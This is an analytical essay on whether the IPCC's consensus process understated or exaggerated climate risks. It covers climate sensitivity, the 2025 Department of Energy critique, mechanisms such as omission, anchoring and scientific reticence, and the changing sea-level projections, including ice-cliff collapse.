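In earlier assessments, the IPCC based its temperature ranges mainly on the spread of the models, counting each model about equally. The same method would have made the 2021 projections too high. For that report, the IPCC instead combined the models with observed warming and with separate estimates of climate sensitivity from physics, the historical record and ancient climates, which gave the hot models less influence on the global temperature projections.

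The IPCC corrected this exaggeration before publication. Although that meant lowering an alarming result, its range for climate sensitivity suggests that it wasn't simply avoiding drama. Compared with the 2013 report, the IPCC narrowed the likely range more at the reassuring low end, which rose from 1.5 to 2.5°C, than at the high end, which fell from 4.5 to 4°C.

Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* that many studies still gave every model equal weight. Those studies could exaggerate future warming even though the IPCC's own temperature projections did not.

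### The Department of Energy's critique

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all established critics of mainstream climate science. More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025). The National Academies published their own assessment that September, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, rather than a point-by-point reply.

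The department's authors argued that overly sensitive models and implausible emissions scenarios had together exaggerated future warming. They were largely right about how people had used the scenarios, but their criticism of the models no longer applied to the IPCC, which had discounted the overly sensitive ones four years earlier. Hausfather allows for both problems by using the new scenarios and a model calibrated to the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity, and he still estimates 2.9°C of warming under current policies.

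They also wrote that American tide gauges, taken together, showed no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise. The scientists led by Dessler and Kopp disputed this. Sinking land and natural variability can hide an acceleration at a single gauge, and the global record clearly shows one.

A third claim was that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend. Whether this is true depends partly on which kinds one counts. The IPCC had low confidence in long-term trends in tornadoes and in the total number of hurricanes, so it had not exaggerated those trends. The evidence of change is much stronger for heat and heavy rain, which the National Academies included among the effects already under way. Overall, the Academies concluded that the US government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health was accurate, and that later evidence had strengthened it.

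### Does the direction depend on the working group?

The 2007 assessment fits a simple pattern in which Working Group I was too cautious with thin evidence and Working Group II was too alarming. Working Group I left accelerating ice flow out of its table, while Working Group II took a figure for African harvests from a source that PBL could not trace and put it in a summary with high confidence.

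Part of the difference comes from the subject. Physical scientists can often test a model against measurements. The impact authors had to judge effects on farming, health and wildlife in places with little published research, so they relied more on local case studies and on reports not published in journals. Once they had decided to summarise the main dangers, they were likely to include a striking figure from a weak source.

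The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, though. PBL examined only the regional part of Working Group II's report, and nobody has checked Working Group I's chapters in the same way. Some of Working Group I's projections have also been too high, including its central projections of warming and sea-level rise in 1990.

The need for agreement alone also cannot explain errors in both directions, since the two groups wrote under the same consensus rules. In 2007 they differed in what they did when the evidence was insufficient and in which mistake they were more willing to risk.

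## How can the search for agreement hide extreme outcomes?

The word "consensus" is too broad to explain whatever went wrong in 2007. Critics have variously blamed leaving out what a group cannot agree on, reporting only what everyone accepts, anchoring on earlier figures, fear of attack, personal reticence, and government approval of the wording. Some of these narrow a range at both ends, and others push estimates toward reassurance. Several don't depend on seeking agreement, since they would also affect a scientist writing alone.

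### Leaving out what a group cannot agree on

A team that cannot agree on the size of an effect may give no figure for it, as the IPCC did with accelerating ice flow. The omission can greatly change the estimated risk of extreme outcomes even when it has little effect on the central estimate.

Suppose the coastal town with the 83-centimetre wall commissions a new projection. Everyone accepts that warming seawater and melting glaciers will raise the sea by about 40 centimetres, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Faster ice flow has a 90% chance of adding 5 centimetres and a 10% chance of adding 60, but the assessors leave it out because they cannot agree on it.

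With ice flow included, nine-tenths of the probability lies on a bell curve centred on 45 centimetres and one-tenth on a curve centred on 100. The chance that the rise stays below x centimetres is

0.9 × Φ((x − 45) / 10) + 0.1 × Φ((x − 100) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. At 100 centimetres this comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so 100 centimetres is the 95th percentile.

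| | Ice flow left out | Ice flow included |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 24 cm | 29 cm |
| Median | 40 cm | 46 cm |
| 95th percentile | 56 cm | 100 cm |
| Chance of topping the wall | Less than 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 1 in 10 |

The omission lowers the median by 6 centimetres and the 95th percentile by 44 centimetres. The projection would probably still match measurements quite well.

Leaving out the disputed process made the projection too low only because that process adds water to the ocean. If the assessors had instead disagreed about extra Antarctic snowfall, which takes water out of the ocean, leaving it out would have made the projection too high. Omissions therefore create a consistent bias only when the disputed processes mostly work in the same direction. Thawing permafrost, which IPCC projections also left out, adds to warming. Permafrost holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon,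 more than twice as much as the atmosphere, according to Brysse and colleagues. But when Working Group II left out a likely gain in forest growth in northern Asia, it made the effects of climate change look worse.

It is also hard to tell whether an omission comes from disagreement or ignorance. Richard Alley, an IPCC lead author, said of the 2007 ice-sheet decision that the authors "dug [their] heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer. A scientist working alone could decline to answer for the same reason.

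### Reporting only what everyone accepts

Suppose nine experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 30%. The median is 1%, and the average is

(9 × 1 + 30) / 10 = 3.9%

The median of 1% and the average of 3.9% both fit the IPCC's term "very unlikely", which covers anything up to 10%. A reader who sees only that term cannot tell that one expert put the risk thirty times as high as the others did. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million using the median, $39 million using the average and $300 million using the tenth expert's figure.

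The assessment understates the risk when it adopts the majority's wording without recording the objection. If the wording required unanimity, the tenth expert would have to reject "very unlikely", and the narrowest standard term that all ten could sign would be "unlikely", which covers anything up to 33%. That is vaguer and more alarming than nine of them would like.

For a quantity such as sea-level rise, dropping outlying views makes the range too narrow at both ends. Rare disasters are different because a probability cannot go below zero. When most experts say 1%, a dissenter's estimate can be much higher but only slightly lower, so leaving out dissenters makes the risk look smaller. But if nine experts said 30% and one said 1%, leaving out the dissenter would raise the average from 27.1% to 30% and would not change the median.

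The tenth expert may be wrong, and the other nine may know exactly why, but a planner who has never heard of the disagreement cannot ask them about it.

Van der Sluijs (2010) calls the "underexposure of both scientific and political dissent" the main weakness of the consensus approach. Direct evidence of this underexposure is scarce because a chapter may not mention the views its team dropped. To measure the effect, researchers would need each author's estimate from before the discussion, which the IPCC does not publish.

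### Anchoring on earlier figures

The standard example of anchoring is climate sensitivity, which early assessments put at 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes how the meaning of that range changed, drawing on *Anchoring devices in science for policy*, a 1998 study by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues.

Climate modellers first used sensitivity, how much a model warms when its carbon dioxide doubles, to compare their models. Assessment authors then used the range of results as shorthand for how much the real world would warm. In 1995 Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, presented the range to governments as a key message at the first conference of the UN climate convention. Policymakers came to see sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, and their interest gave scientists a new reason to estimate it more precisely.

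So numbers that first described a set of models had come to describe the Earth. This matters for extreme outcomes because models can share a fault, in which case the true value may lie outside their whole spread.

The IPCC raised the lower end of the range to 2°C in 2007 but returned to 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. The range may have lasted so long because of anchoring, or because the evidence was not good enough to justify a lasting change. In either case, it did not hide extreme warming. The 2021 range of 2.5 to 4°C lies inside the old one. If the new range is right, the old one was too wide, and its midpoint was only a quarter of a degree too low.

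Anchoring would do more harm for ice sheets, where the evidence kept moving in one direction after 2001. The IPCC's central sea-level projections barely changed between 2001 and 2007, but this may not reflect anchoring, because the IPCC calculated the later ones from newer climate models.

### Fear of attack

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) argue in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* that outside pressure could bias a consensus even if every scientist involved is honest. Organised interests attack the findings that threaten them but not the ones that suit them. Scientists try to be fair to critics, so they examine the challenged findings more closely. Over time, the accepted estimate shifts toward the unchallenged ones.

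Their precedent comes from Paul Hirt's research on logging in American national forests. The timber industry, often allied with the US Forest Service, supported studies that found high levels of logging to be sustainable, and hired skilled experts to attack studies that did not. The accepted estimates of sustainable logging were more than twice as high as later work could support.

The direction of the bias this mechanism produces depends on who is attacking. For climate change, Freudenburg and Muselli expected pressure from fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks to make consensus estimates too low. If so, new findings should mostly point to worse outcomes than the consensus did.

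To test this without relying on the IPCC, they collected articles about new research from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. An earlier study had found that these newspapers exaggerated scientific doubt about climate change. The sample covered the two hottest and two coldest months of each year from 1998 to 2002, and of 2008:

| What the new research found | Articles |
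|---|---|
| Worse than previously thought | 117 |
| About as expected | 15 |
| Better than previously thought | 5 |

That is a ratio of 23 to 1, but newspapers do not choose studies at random. Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that findings attract more attention when they differ from earlier estimates. This could explain why so few articles fell in the middle row, but not why bad surprises so outnumbered good ones. Editors may simply prefer bad news. The newspapers' reputation for exaggerating doubt does little to rule out this bias, because a newspaper can give sceptics too much space in its political coverage and still pick the most frightening studies for its science pages.

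If the consensus had been too mild by anything like 23 to 1, most past projections of warming should have been too low, but the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues tested were not. The newspaper count also cannot show that attacks on climate scientists were the cause, because models that lacked the processes behind rapid ice loss would have produced worse-than-expected findings even without the attacks. Freudenburg and Muselli say their results are not definitive and ask for tests by other methods.

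### Personal reticence

Hansen (2007) argues in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that scientists hold back in public even when they are worried in private. A scientist who raises a false alarm may suffer for it soon, while the harm from staying silent comes later and falls mostly on other people. Brysse and colleagues' hypothesis about scientific norms is a broader version of this idea.

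Hansen suspects a "John Mercer effect", named after the glaciologist who warned about West Antarctica in 1978. As Hansen remembers it, people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative before anyone knew who was right. He also believed that cautious scientists had more success getting research funding. After he published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized specific parts of the paper.

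His best evidence comes from a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s. Hansen had told Congress that human-made greenhouse gases were already warming the world, and *Science* titled its report on the conference "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Yet participants told the reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress things "that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is a simple form of directional bias, since the public position was milder than the private one, but the evidence is only a few remarks from one meeting.

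Hansen concedes that he could not prove the same reticence existed about ice sheets, and his own forecast shows why silence is hard to interpret. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. By 2095 the total would be

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm

or about 5 metres. He could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than steady growth would. On this path the ice sheets alone add 4 centimetres between 2025 and 2035, which is about as much as the sea now rises in a decade from all causes together. A glaciologist who declined to endorse 5 metres in 2007 may have been reticent, or may have thought Hansen was wrong.

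Hansen did not blame the IPCC for its caution, which he thought helped make its conclusions authoritative and was probably unavoidable in a document that so many countries had to accept. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to write a separate report on the ice sheets, promptly and in plain language.

### Government approval

Line-by-line approval cannot explain a gap in the chapters, but it could still soften the summary, which is the part that most people read.

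The record is mixed. Approval made the 2007 text on sea level more alarming than the draft, and the Indian government challenged the mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers. In 2021 Luxembourg's delegates proposed that the summary describe human influence on the climate as "unequivocal". Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of that summary with earlier ones, reports that the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Jamaica and others supported the word, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. Saudi Arabia then accepted a small change as a compromise, and the statement passed.

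Government approval can therefore strengthen or weaken the wording, depending on which governments care most about a sentence. But the 2021 dispute is a poor guide to tail risks, because Luxembourg's side could cite ample evidence that people were warming the planet. A government that wanted the summary to include a poorly understood catastrophe would have much less evidence to cite.

### Counting cautious words

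Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) looked for excessive caution in the text of the reports. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, they counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in Working Group I's 2013 report. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". In each part of the report's main text, the strongest terms made up no more than 8% of the total.

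They call this tone "remarkably conservative" and attribute it to the IPCC's own guidelines, the complexity of the subject, and "seepage", in which scientists grow more cautious because people who reject climate science keep attacking them.

But their count leaves out the IPCC's most certain findings, because IPCC authors may state an established fact without a qualifier, as they did when they wrote that the Earth's surface had warmed since the late nineteenth century. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues point this out and think such facts should have their own top rating. They also note that one certain effect can have many uncertain causes. The 2013 summary stated as fact that the planet was taking up energy, then gave confidence ratings for ten separate influences. Four got high or very high confidence and six got medium or low, so a well-established finding added more cautious words than confident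 ones.

The choice of range also affects the count. The town's original projection was a bell curve centred on 50 centimetres with a standard deviation of 20. An author could write that the rise is "likely" to be 31 to 69 centimetres or "very likely" to be 17 to 83. The first statement would count as more cautious, even though both describe the same curve.

The main problem is that the study has no benchmark for how confident the authors should have been. Understating the evidence is also different from understating the danger. If an author writes "medium confidence" when the evidence deserves "high", and the finding is that some kind of storm has not become more common, correcting the error would make the report less alarming. Flinders University's press release about the study, *IPCC undersells climate 'emergency'* (2019), reported that the IPCC's language was overly conservative and that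 the threats were "therefore" much greater than its reports suggest, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

The count is more useful for checking whether governments made the summary more tentative. If they had, its ratings should be lower on average than those in the chapters, but the averages are nearly the same throughout the report. Governments may still have removed some findings altogether, which this method could not detect.

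### Counting degrees

Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophic risks, and his co-authors counted how often IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019 mentioned different temperatures (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021, *Betting on the best case*). They searched for every temperature from 1.5°C upward written in the form "3°C", then compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely different amounts of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, up from just over 410 at the time. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% but made up less than 1% of the mentions. Over half of all the mentions were of 1.5°C.

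*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022), covered the first through sixth IPCC assessments. The first four gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. The fifth focused more on lower temperatures, and in the sixth only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2°C.

Many of the matches at higher temperatures did not refer to global warming. Working Group II's 2014 report mentioned 8°C three times, but two of those mentions referred to local warming in the Arctic or the temperature that suits salmon. In the follow-up, Jehn and colleagues estimated that 70 to 90% of the mentions up to 4°C referred to a change in global temperature, but only 10 to 40% of the mentions above 4°C did. Correcting for this would widen the gap.

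Other objections would make the gap smaller. After both papers were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers replied that most research on impacts uses the RCP8.5 scenario, which implies more than 4°C of warming, so a chapter can describe such warming in detail while rarely mentioning "4°C". One commenter on *Betting on the best case* added that the probabilities dated from before the Paris Agreement and that newer estimates gave extreme warming a lower probability. Jehn accepted that the gap had shrunk but not that it had closed. He also reported that mentions of RCP8.5 had grown by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, so a change of vocabulary could not explain the whole shift.

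A similar dispute followed *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argued that researchers poorly understood the worst climate futures. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) answered in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientific and public debate already prioritized catastrophic scenarios. Kemp and colleagues objected in their *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting high-emission scenarios in an IPCC report is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. They have a point, since a study can use RCP8.5 to project maize yields without considering famine or war, but counting mentions of temperatures is a poor measure for much the same reason.

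Neither count is good evidence against consensus. The first four assessments also required agreement, yet they covered lower and higher levels of warming fairly evenly, so the need for agreement cannot explain why the balance later changed. The Paris Agreement of 2015 explains it much better. It set goals of 1.5 and 2°C, and governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Jehn and colleagues also think this is the likely cause. The shift may still leave planners with too little information about 3°C of warming, but that would be because governments asked about lower temperatures.

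### If experts did not have to agree

Only some of these mechanisms depend on experts having to agree.

| Mechanism | Usual error | If experts did not have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out disputed effects | Range narrowing, plus directional bias if most of the disputed effects are harmful | Would shrink, but some experts would still decline to give a figure |
| Reporting only what all accept | Range narrowing, plus directional bias for rare disasters | Would disappear |
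| Anchoring | Outdated ranges, which may be too wide or too narrow | Would remain |
| Fear of attack | Directional bias, away from findings that powerful critics dislike | Would remain |
| Personal reticence | Directional bias toward reassurance | Would remain in public, but shrink in private |
| Government approval | Either direction | Would remain in the summary |

Fear of attack and personal reticence are the mechanisms most likely to bias estimates toward reassurance, and both act on individuals. Ending the search for agreement could make them worse. Hansen's group lost its funding when his 1981 paper displeased the Department of Energy, whereas scientists who write an IPCC chapter share responsibility for an alarming sentence with their whole team.

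Asking experts privately would reduce reticence and reveal the one expert in ten who says 30%. It would be less effective against anchoring, because experts who have all read the last IPCC report may start from the same figures even if they never meet.

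## How has the IPCC reported extreme sea-level rise since 2007?

The IPCC has published three new sets of sea-level projections since 2007, and all of them count faster ice flow in the total. They appeared in the Fifth Assessment (2013), a special report on the ocean and the frozen parts of the planet (2019) and the Sixth Assessment (2021). The IPCC (2021) put all three on one baseline, the average sea level of 1995–2014. For 2100 with very high emissions, the figures are:

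| Report | Central estimate (m) | Range (m) | Antarctica's part of the range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.95 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| 2019 | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| 2021, medium confidence | 0.77 | 0.63 to 1.01 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| 2021, low-confidence processes added | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.60 | 0.02 to 0.56 |

All rows show likely ranges except the bottom one, for which the IPCC did not assess a probability. Between 2013 and 2021, the upper end of the likely range rose by only 6 centimetres, while the lower end rose by 14. The IPCC made a larger change by including the bottom row.

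### "Several tenths of a metre"

By 2013 the IPCC had enough new research to estimate how much faster ice flow would add to sea level. It judged that changes in Antarctic ice flow would probably contribute between −2 and 18.5 centimetres by 2100. The range comes from *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, a 2022 review by Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, some of whom helped write the chapters it compares.

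They also trusted the models less. As in 2007, they started from the 5th to 95th percentile of the model results, but they widened that range to allow for faults in the models and gave it only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

But the IPCC left out two sources of higher figures. One was projections based on the past relationship between temperature and sea level, the method Rahmstorf had used in 2007. Many of these were up to twice as high as the projections from physical models. Yale Climate Connections reported that the IPCC discounted them because there was "no consensus in the scientific community about their reliability", and that Rahmstorf thought this too conservative. The other was a survey of ice-sheet experts, which the IPCC set aside because no other evidence supported it and nobody had documented the experts' reasoning. As in 2007, the IPCC included a figure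 in the table only if there was some agreement behind it.

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) concluded that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on ground below sea level could raise the sea substantially above the likely range this century. It expressed medium confidence that the extra rise "would not exceed several tenths of a metre".

This was better than the 2007 summary's statement that larger values were possible, because it named the process and gave a rough limit on its size. If "several tenths" means 0.3 to 0.5 m, a collapse could raise the top of the range from 0.95 m to 1.25–1.45 m. But readers had to add this themselves, and the IPCC gave no probability that a collapse would start.

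### Why readers took the likely range for a limit

Up to a third of the probability lies outside the IPCC's "likely" range, which the everyday sense of the word does not convey. For sea level, more of that third probably lies above the range than below it, because ice sheets can lose ice much faster than snowfall can replace it. If three-quarters of that third lies above the range, the chance of sea level exceeding the range could be as high as one in four.

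The 2013 sentence about collapse may have made the misreading worse, because a reader who thought an Antarctic collapse far-fetched could conclude that sea-level rise would almost certainly stay near or below 0.95 m.

In a 2020 paper, several past and present IPCC authors argued that sea-level rise above the projected range was far more probable than rise below it, and that the IPCC's terminology could unintentionally mask the worst cases. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative (ICCI), a network that campaigns on the loss of ice and snow, summarises the paper in *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*.

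Slangen and colleagues found that global sea level from 2007 to 2018 was close to the centre of the range the IPCC projected in 2013, as were the contributions of both ice sheets. But eleven years of data are very little evidence about an ice-sheet collapse later in the century.

### 2019: a critic takes charge

Oppenheimer, the best-known critic of the 2007 omission, co-led the sea-level chapter of the 2019 report. His team replaced the 2013 figures for Antarctic ice flow, which were the same for every emissions scenario, with model results that depended on warming. This raised the central estimate for very high emissions by 10 centimetres and slightly lowered the one for low emissions. The difference between the scenarios may have been too large, because two of the models left out the extra snowfall that a warmer Antarctica would receive.

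The team left marine ice-cliff instability out of its main projections. In this disputed process, tall ice cliffs at the sea collapse under their own weight and expose further cliffs. A well-known model of it had projected far more sea-level rise than other models, but it produced too much surface melting, which made its estimates of the amount and timing of ice loss unreliable. Robert DeConto, who had helped build that model, was one of the chapter's authors.

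A chapter led by Oppenheimer also left a contested ice process out of its headline range. Unlike the 2007 report, it suggested that people with little tolerance for risk could plan with figures from a new survey of experts instead.

### Two kinds of projection in 2021

In 2021 the IPCC divided its sea-level projections by how well scientists understood the ice processes involved. The medium-confidence projections include melting, snowfall and ordinary glacier retreat. The low-confidence projections add ice-cliff collapse and the judgments of ice-sheet experts.

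To combine methods that disagree, the authors used a "probability box". They did not average the methods or vote on them. They took the lowest 17th percentile that any method gave and the highest 83rd percentile. For very high emissions, the figures in metres are:

| Method | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes | 0.63 to 1.01 | 0.98 to 1.88 |
| Ice-cliff model | 0.82 to 1.19 | 2.57 to 4.82 |
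| Expert judgment | 0.70 to 1.60 | 1.22 to 2.94 |
| **Low-confidence projection** | **0.63 to 1.60** | **0.98 to 4.82** |

This avoids one way that agreement can hide extremes, because a method that gives a high figure sets the top of the range even if every other method gives a lower one. However, the resulting range has no clear probability. One method implies a 17% chance that sea-level rise will pass 1.60 m, but that can't be taken as the overall chance.

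The 2021 chapter also reported more extreme possibilities. Benjamin Horton, a review editor of the chapter, gives the IPCC's two high-end figures for 2100 as 1.6 and 2.3 m in an article reposted on johansen.se. The higher figure is the 95th percentile. Horton and his co-workers have since calculated a 95th percentile of 1.9 m for planners who need one number.

The IPCC also described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", a plausible chain of events without a numerical probability. In it, the ice shelves around Antarctica disintegrate early, the ice behind them becomes unstable over wide areas, and Greenland melts and discharges ice faster than projected. Together these could add more than a metre to the sea-level rise expected by 2100 under high emissions.

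The AR6 Summary for Policymakers stated that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out" with very high emissions. The worst figures in the 2007 chapter had not reached that report's summary. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* listed this statement among the report's main new features. The post also welcomed projections for 2100 that had gone up again. They were higher than in 2013, but for very high emissions the central estimate was 4 cm lower than in 2019 and the top of the likely range was 6 cm lower.

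The figures for 2300 grew much more:

| Report | Rise by 2300 with high emissions (m) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| 2019 | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| 2021, without ice-cliff collapse | 1.7 to 6.8 |
| 2021, with ice-cliff collapse | Up to 16 |

The IPCC had low confidence in its 2021 figures for 2300. With low emissions, it projected 0.3 to 3.1 m.

### How an ice cliff might collapse

The 16-metre figure depends on the following sequence, which nobody has seen happen on the scale that the projections require:

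1. Warm air melts the surface of a floating ice shelf. The meltwater runs into cracks and forces them open until the shelf breaks up.
2. The shelf no longer holds back the glacier behind it, and the edge of the grounded ice becomes a cliff.
3. If the cliff is too tall, the ice isn't strong enough to support its own weight, and the face breaks off.
4. Where the ground slopes downward inland, the ice behind is thicker. The new cliff is taller than the last one, so it fails too.

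Ice at the point of floating has about 11% of its thickness above the water. If cliffs fail at a height of roughly 100 metres, the ice must be at least about 900 metres thick (100 / 0.11). Ice 1,500 metres thick would form a cliff of about 165 metres. The ice in parts of West Antarctica is thick enough for this, and the bed beneath it deepens inland.

In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025), Stokes, Bamber and colleagues distinguish cliff collapse from marine ice-sheet instability, an older idea that does not require cliffs to break. In marine ice-sheet instability, a glacier retreats into deeper water, where its edge is thicker and more ice flows into the sea, which causes further retreat. Some scientists think this has already begun in West Antarctica, but they have no such evidence for cliff collapse.

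### From more than a metre to 34 centimetres

In 2016 DeConto and David Pollard added ice-cliff collapse to a model of Antarctica and found that ice loss there could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions kept growing. One argument for including ice-cliff collapse was that sea level was several metres higher in some past warm periods, and ice-sheet models had tended to lose too little ice to explain the difference.

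Tamsin Edwards and colleagues re-examined the 2016 results in 2019. They found that Antarctica's most likely contribution by 2100 was about 45 cm, and that a model could reproduce the past sea levels without cliff collapse. DeConto's team published a revised model in 2021, which the IPCC used. For very high emissions, the model projected a contribution from Antarctica of 34 cm by 2100, with a range of 19 to 53 cm.

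The estimate for this century therefore fell by about two-thirds in five years. In the revised model, most of the ice loss comes later, and Antarctica adds about 7 to 14 m to sea level by 2300.

The revision also makes the 2013 report look better. Its phrase "several tenths of a metre" is a fair description of 0.34 m, though it seemed far too mild after the 2016 paper. The IPCC's 2021 storyline is more severe partly because it adds rapid ice loss from Greenland.

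In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem of Dartmouth College and colleagues simulated ice-cliff collapse at Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica. Earlier projections that included such collapse had all come from a single model. Morlighem's team put a more physically based rule for cliff failure into three models and removed the floating ice in front of the glacier. In all three, Thwaites did not retreat further this century. The team then moved the glacier's edge back to deeper ground to create a taller cliff. The ice sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff and slowed the collapse.

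This is the strongest evidence so far against rapid ice-cliff collapse before 2100. It is weaker evidence about 2150 or 2300, and it covers one part of Antarctica. Stokes and colleagues, who include DeConto, accept that the process might not occur this century but note that the IPCC did not rule it out.

Recent work also suggests that Antarctica could lose more ice than the IPCC's central estimate even without collapsing ice cliffs. Perrette and Mengel (2025), in *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites*, combined the IPCC's component projections with measurements from tide gauges, satellites and GPS stations. Their central projection for 2100 under very high emissions was about 91 centimetres, which is 14 centimetres above the IPCC's but within its likely range. The projection was higher mainly because they estimated that Antarctica would contribute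 23 centimetres more. That estimate depends on their assumption about how Antarctic ice loss responds to temperature, and they acknowledge that other assumptions are equally valid.

A June 2026 article in *Nature*, summarised in ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans*, found that the current rate of Antarctic ice loss predicts the continent's contribution to sea-level rise well until about 2055, regardless of emissions. After that, instabilities could make the loss much faster. Even after thirty years of ice loss at the expected rate, a city might still not know how high a sea wall it needs for the following fifty.

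### Was the IPCC right to include it?

Morlighem argues that extreme projections can do harm, because planners use them to decide how high to build sea walls and whether to move people away from the coast. If the physics is wrong, some of that construction and relocation would be unnecessary. The IPCC's highest projections are open to this criticism to the extent that they depend on collapsing ice cliffs.

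Without the ice-cliff row in the table of methods, the low-confidence range for 2100 is still 0.63 to 1.60 m, because its top comes from expert judgment. The experts may have had collapsing cliffs in mind, so the two methods are not entirely separate. Removing the row lowers the top of the range from 4.82 to 2.94 m for 2150, and from 16 to about 7 m for 2300.

A reader can do this calculation because the IPCC published each method separately. That is a strong argument for including a disputed process under its own label, since anyone who distrusts it can remove it. Separate labels also answer the worry that a rough estimate gains authority from appearing in an IPCC report, but only for people who read the chapter. People who read only the summary's warning about 5 m by 2150 would not learn that the figure comes from one ice-cliff model.

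The history also supports keeping the process out of the likely range. If the 2019 report had included the 2016 result in its main projection, the top of the range would have jumped and then dropped sharply two years later. Critics of the IPCC would have called the drop a retreat, as they did in 2007, even though a problem with melting in one model would have caused it.

### Telling readers that the experts disagree

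Robert Kopp, a lead author of the 2021 chapter, and colleagues explained the thinking behind it in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023). They use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty that scientists cannot express in one agreed set of probabilities. Kopp's co-authors include Oppenheimer and Jessica O'Reilly, who had studied how the 2007 projection came about.

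After the IPCC publishes its projections, national and regional bodies adapt the figures for their own coasts, and planning agencies simplify them again. A caveat in a separate sentence can easily disappear along the way, leaving only the likely range. The 2021 report therefore gave the ambiguous part its own numbers and showed it on the same graph as the main projections, using pale shading with one band for the 17th to 83rd percentiles and a thinner one for the 5th to 95th.

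This is the designers' own account, and it does not establish that readers now understand the figures better. There are signs, though, that coverage of the projections repeats the warning. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* gives the likely range for medium emissions as 44 to 76 centimetres and explains in the next sentence that the IPCC could not rule out a higher rise.

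### The seventh assessment

The IPCC has not yet published sea-level projections for its Seventh Assessment. Working Group I's authors met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November 2026 to address expert reviewers' comments on their first draft. One chapter had received more than 4,000 comments, according to *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026).

The governments' dispute over the timeline mostly concerns volumes other than the one with the sea-level figures. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking the IPCC to publish its volumes on impacts and mitigation after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. Publishing them later could deprive that review of evidence, but the request does not show that governments want to soften the sea-level figures.

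Some scientists are worried about what the next summary will contain. Helen Millman and colleagues argued in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in April 2026 that planners should prepare for more than 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions stay on a fairly high path. They called a rise of over 2 m this century "a real possibility" and wanted the IPCC to keep reflecting such risks. Klein and Pearson (2026) stress in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* that the figures should be in the Summary for Policymakers.

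For the emissions path that Millman and colleagues consider, the IPCC's 2021 likely range was 0.55 to 0.90 m. Planning for more than 1 m therefore means planning for an unlikely outcome, which is sensible for a city that must avoid flooding. Their point that the sea is following the IPCC's middle to high paths is less persuasive. The 2021 central estimates for 2030 are 9 cm in four of the five scenarios and 10 cm in the highest, so we can hardly tell from measurements yet which path the sea is following.

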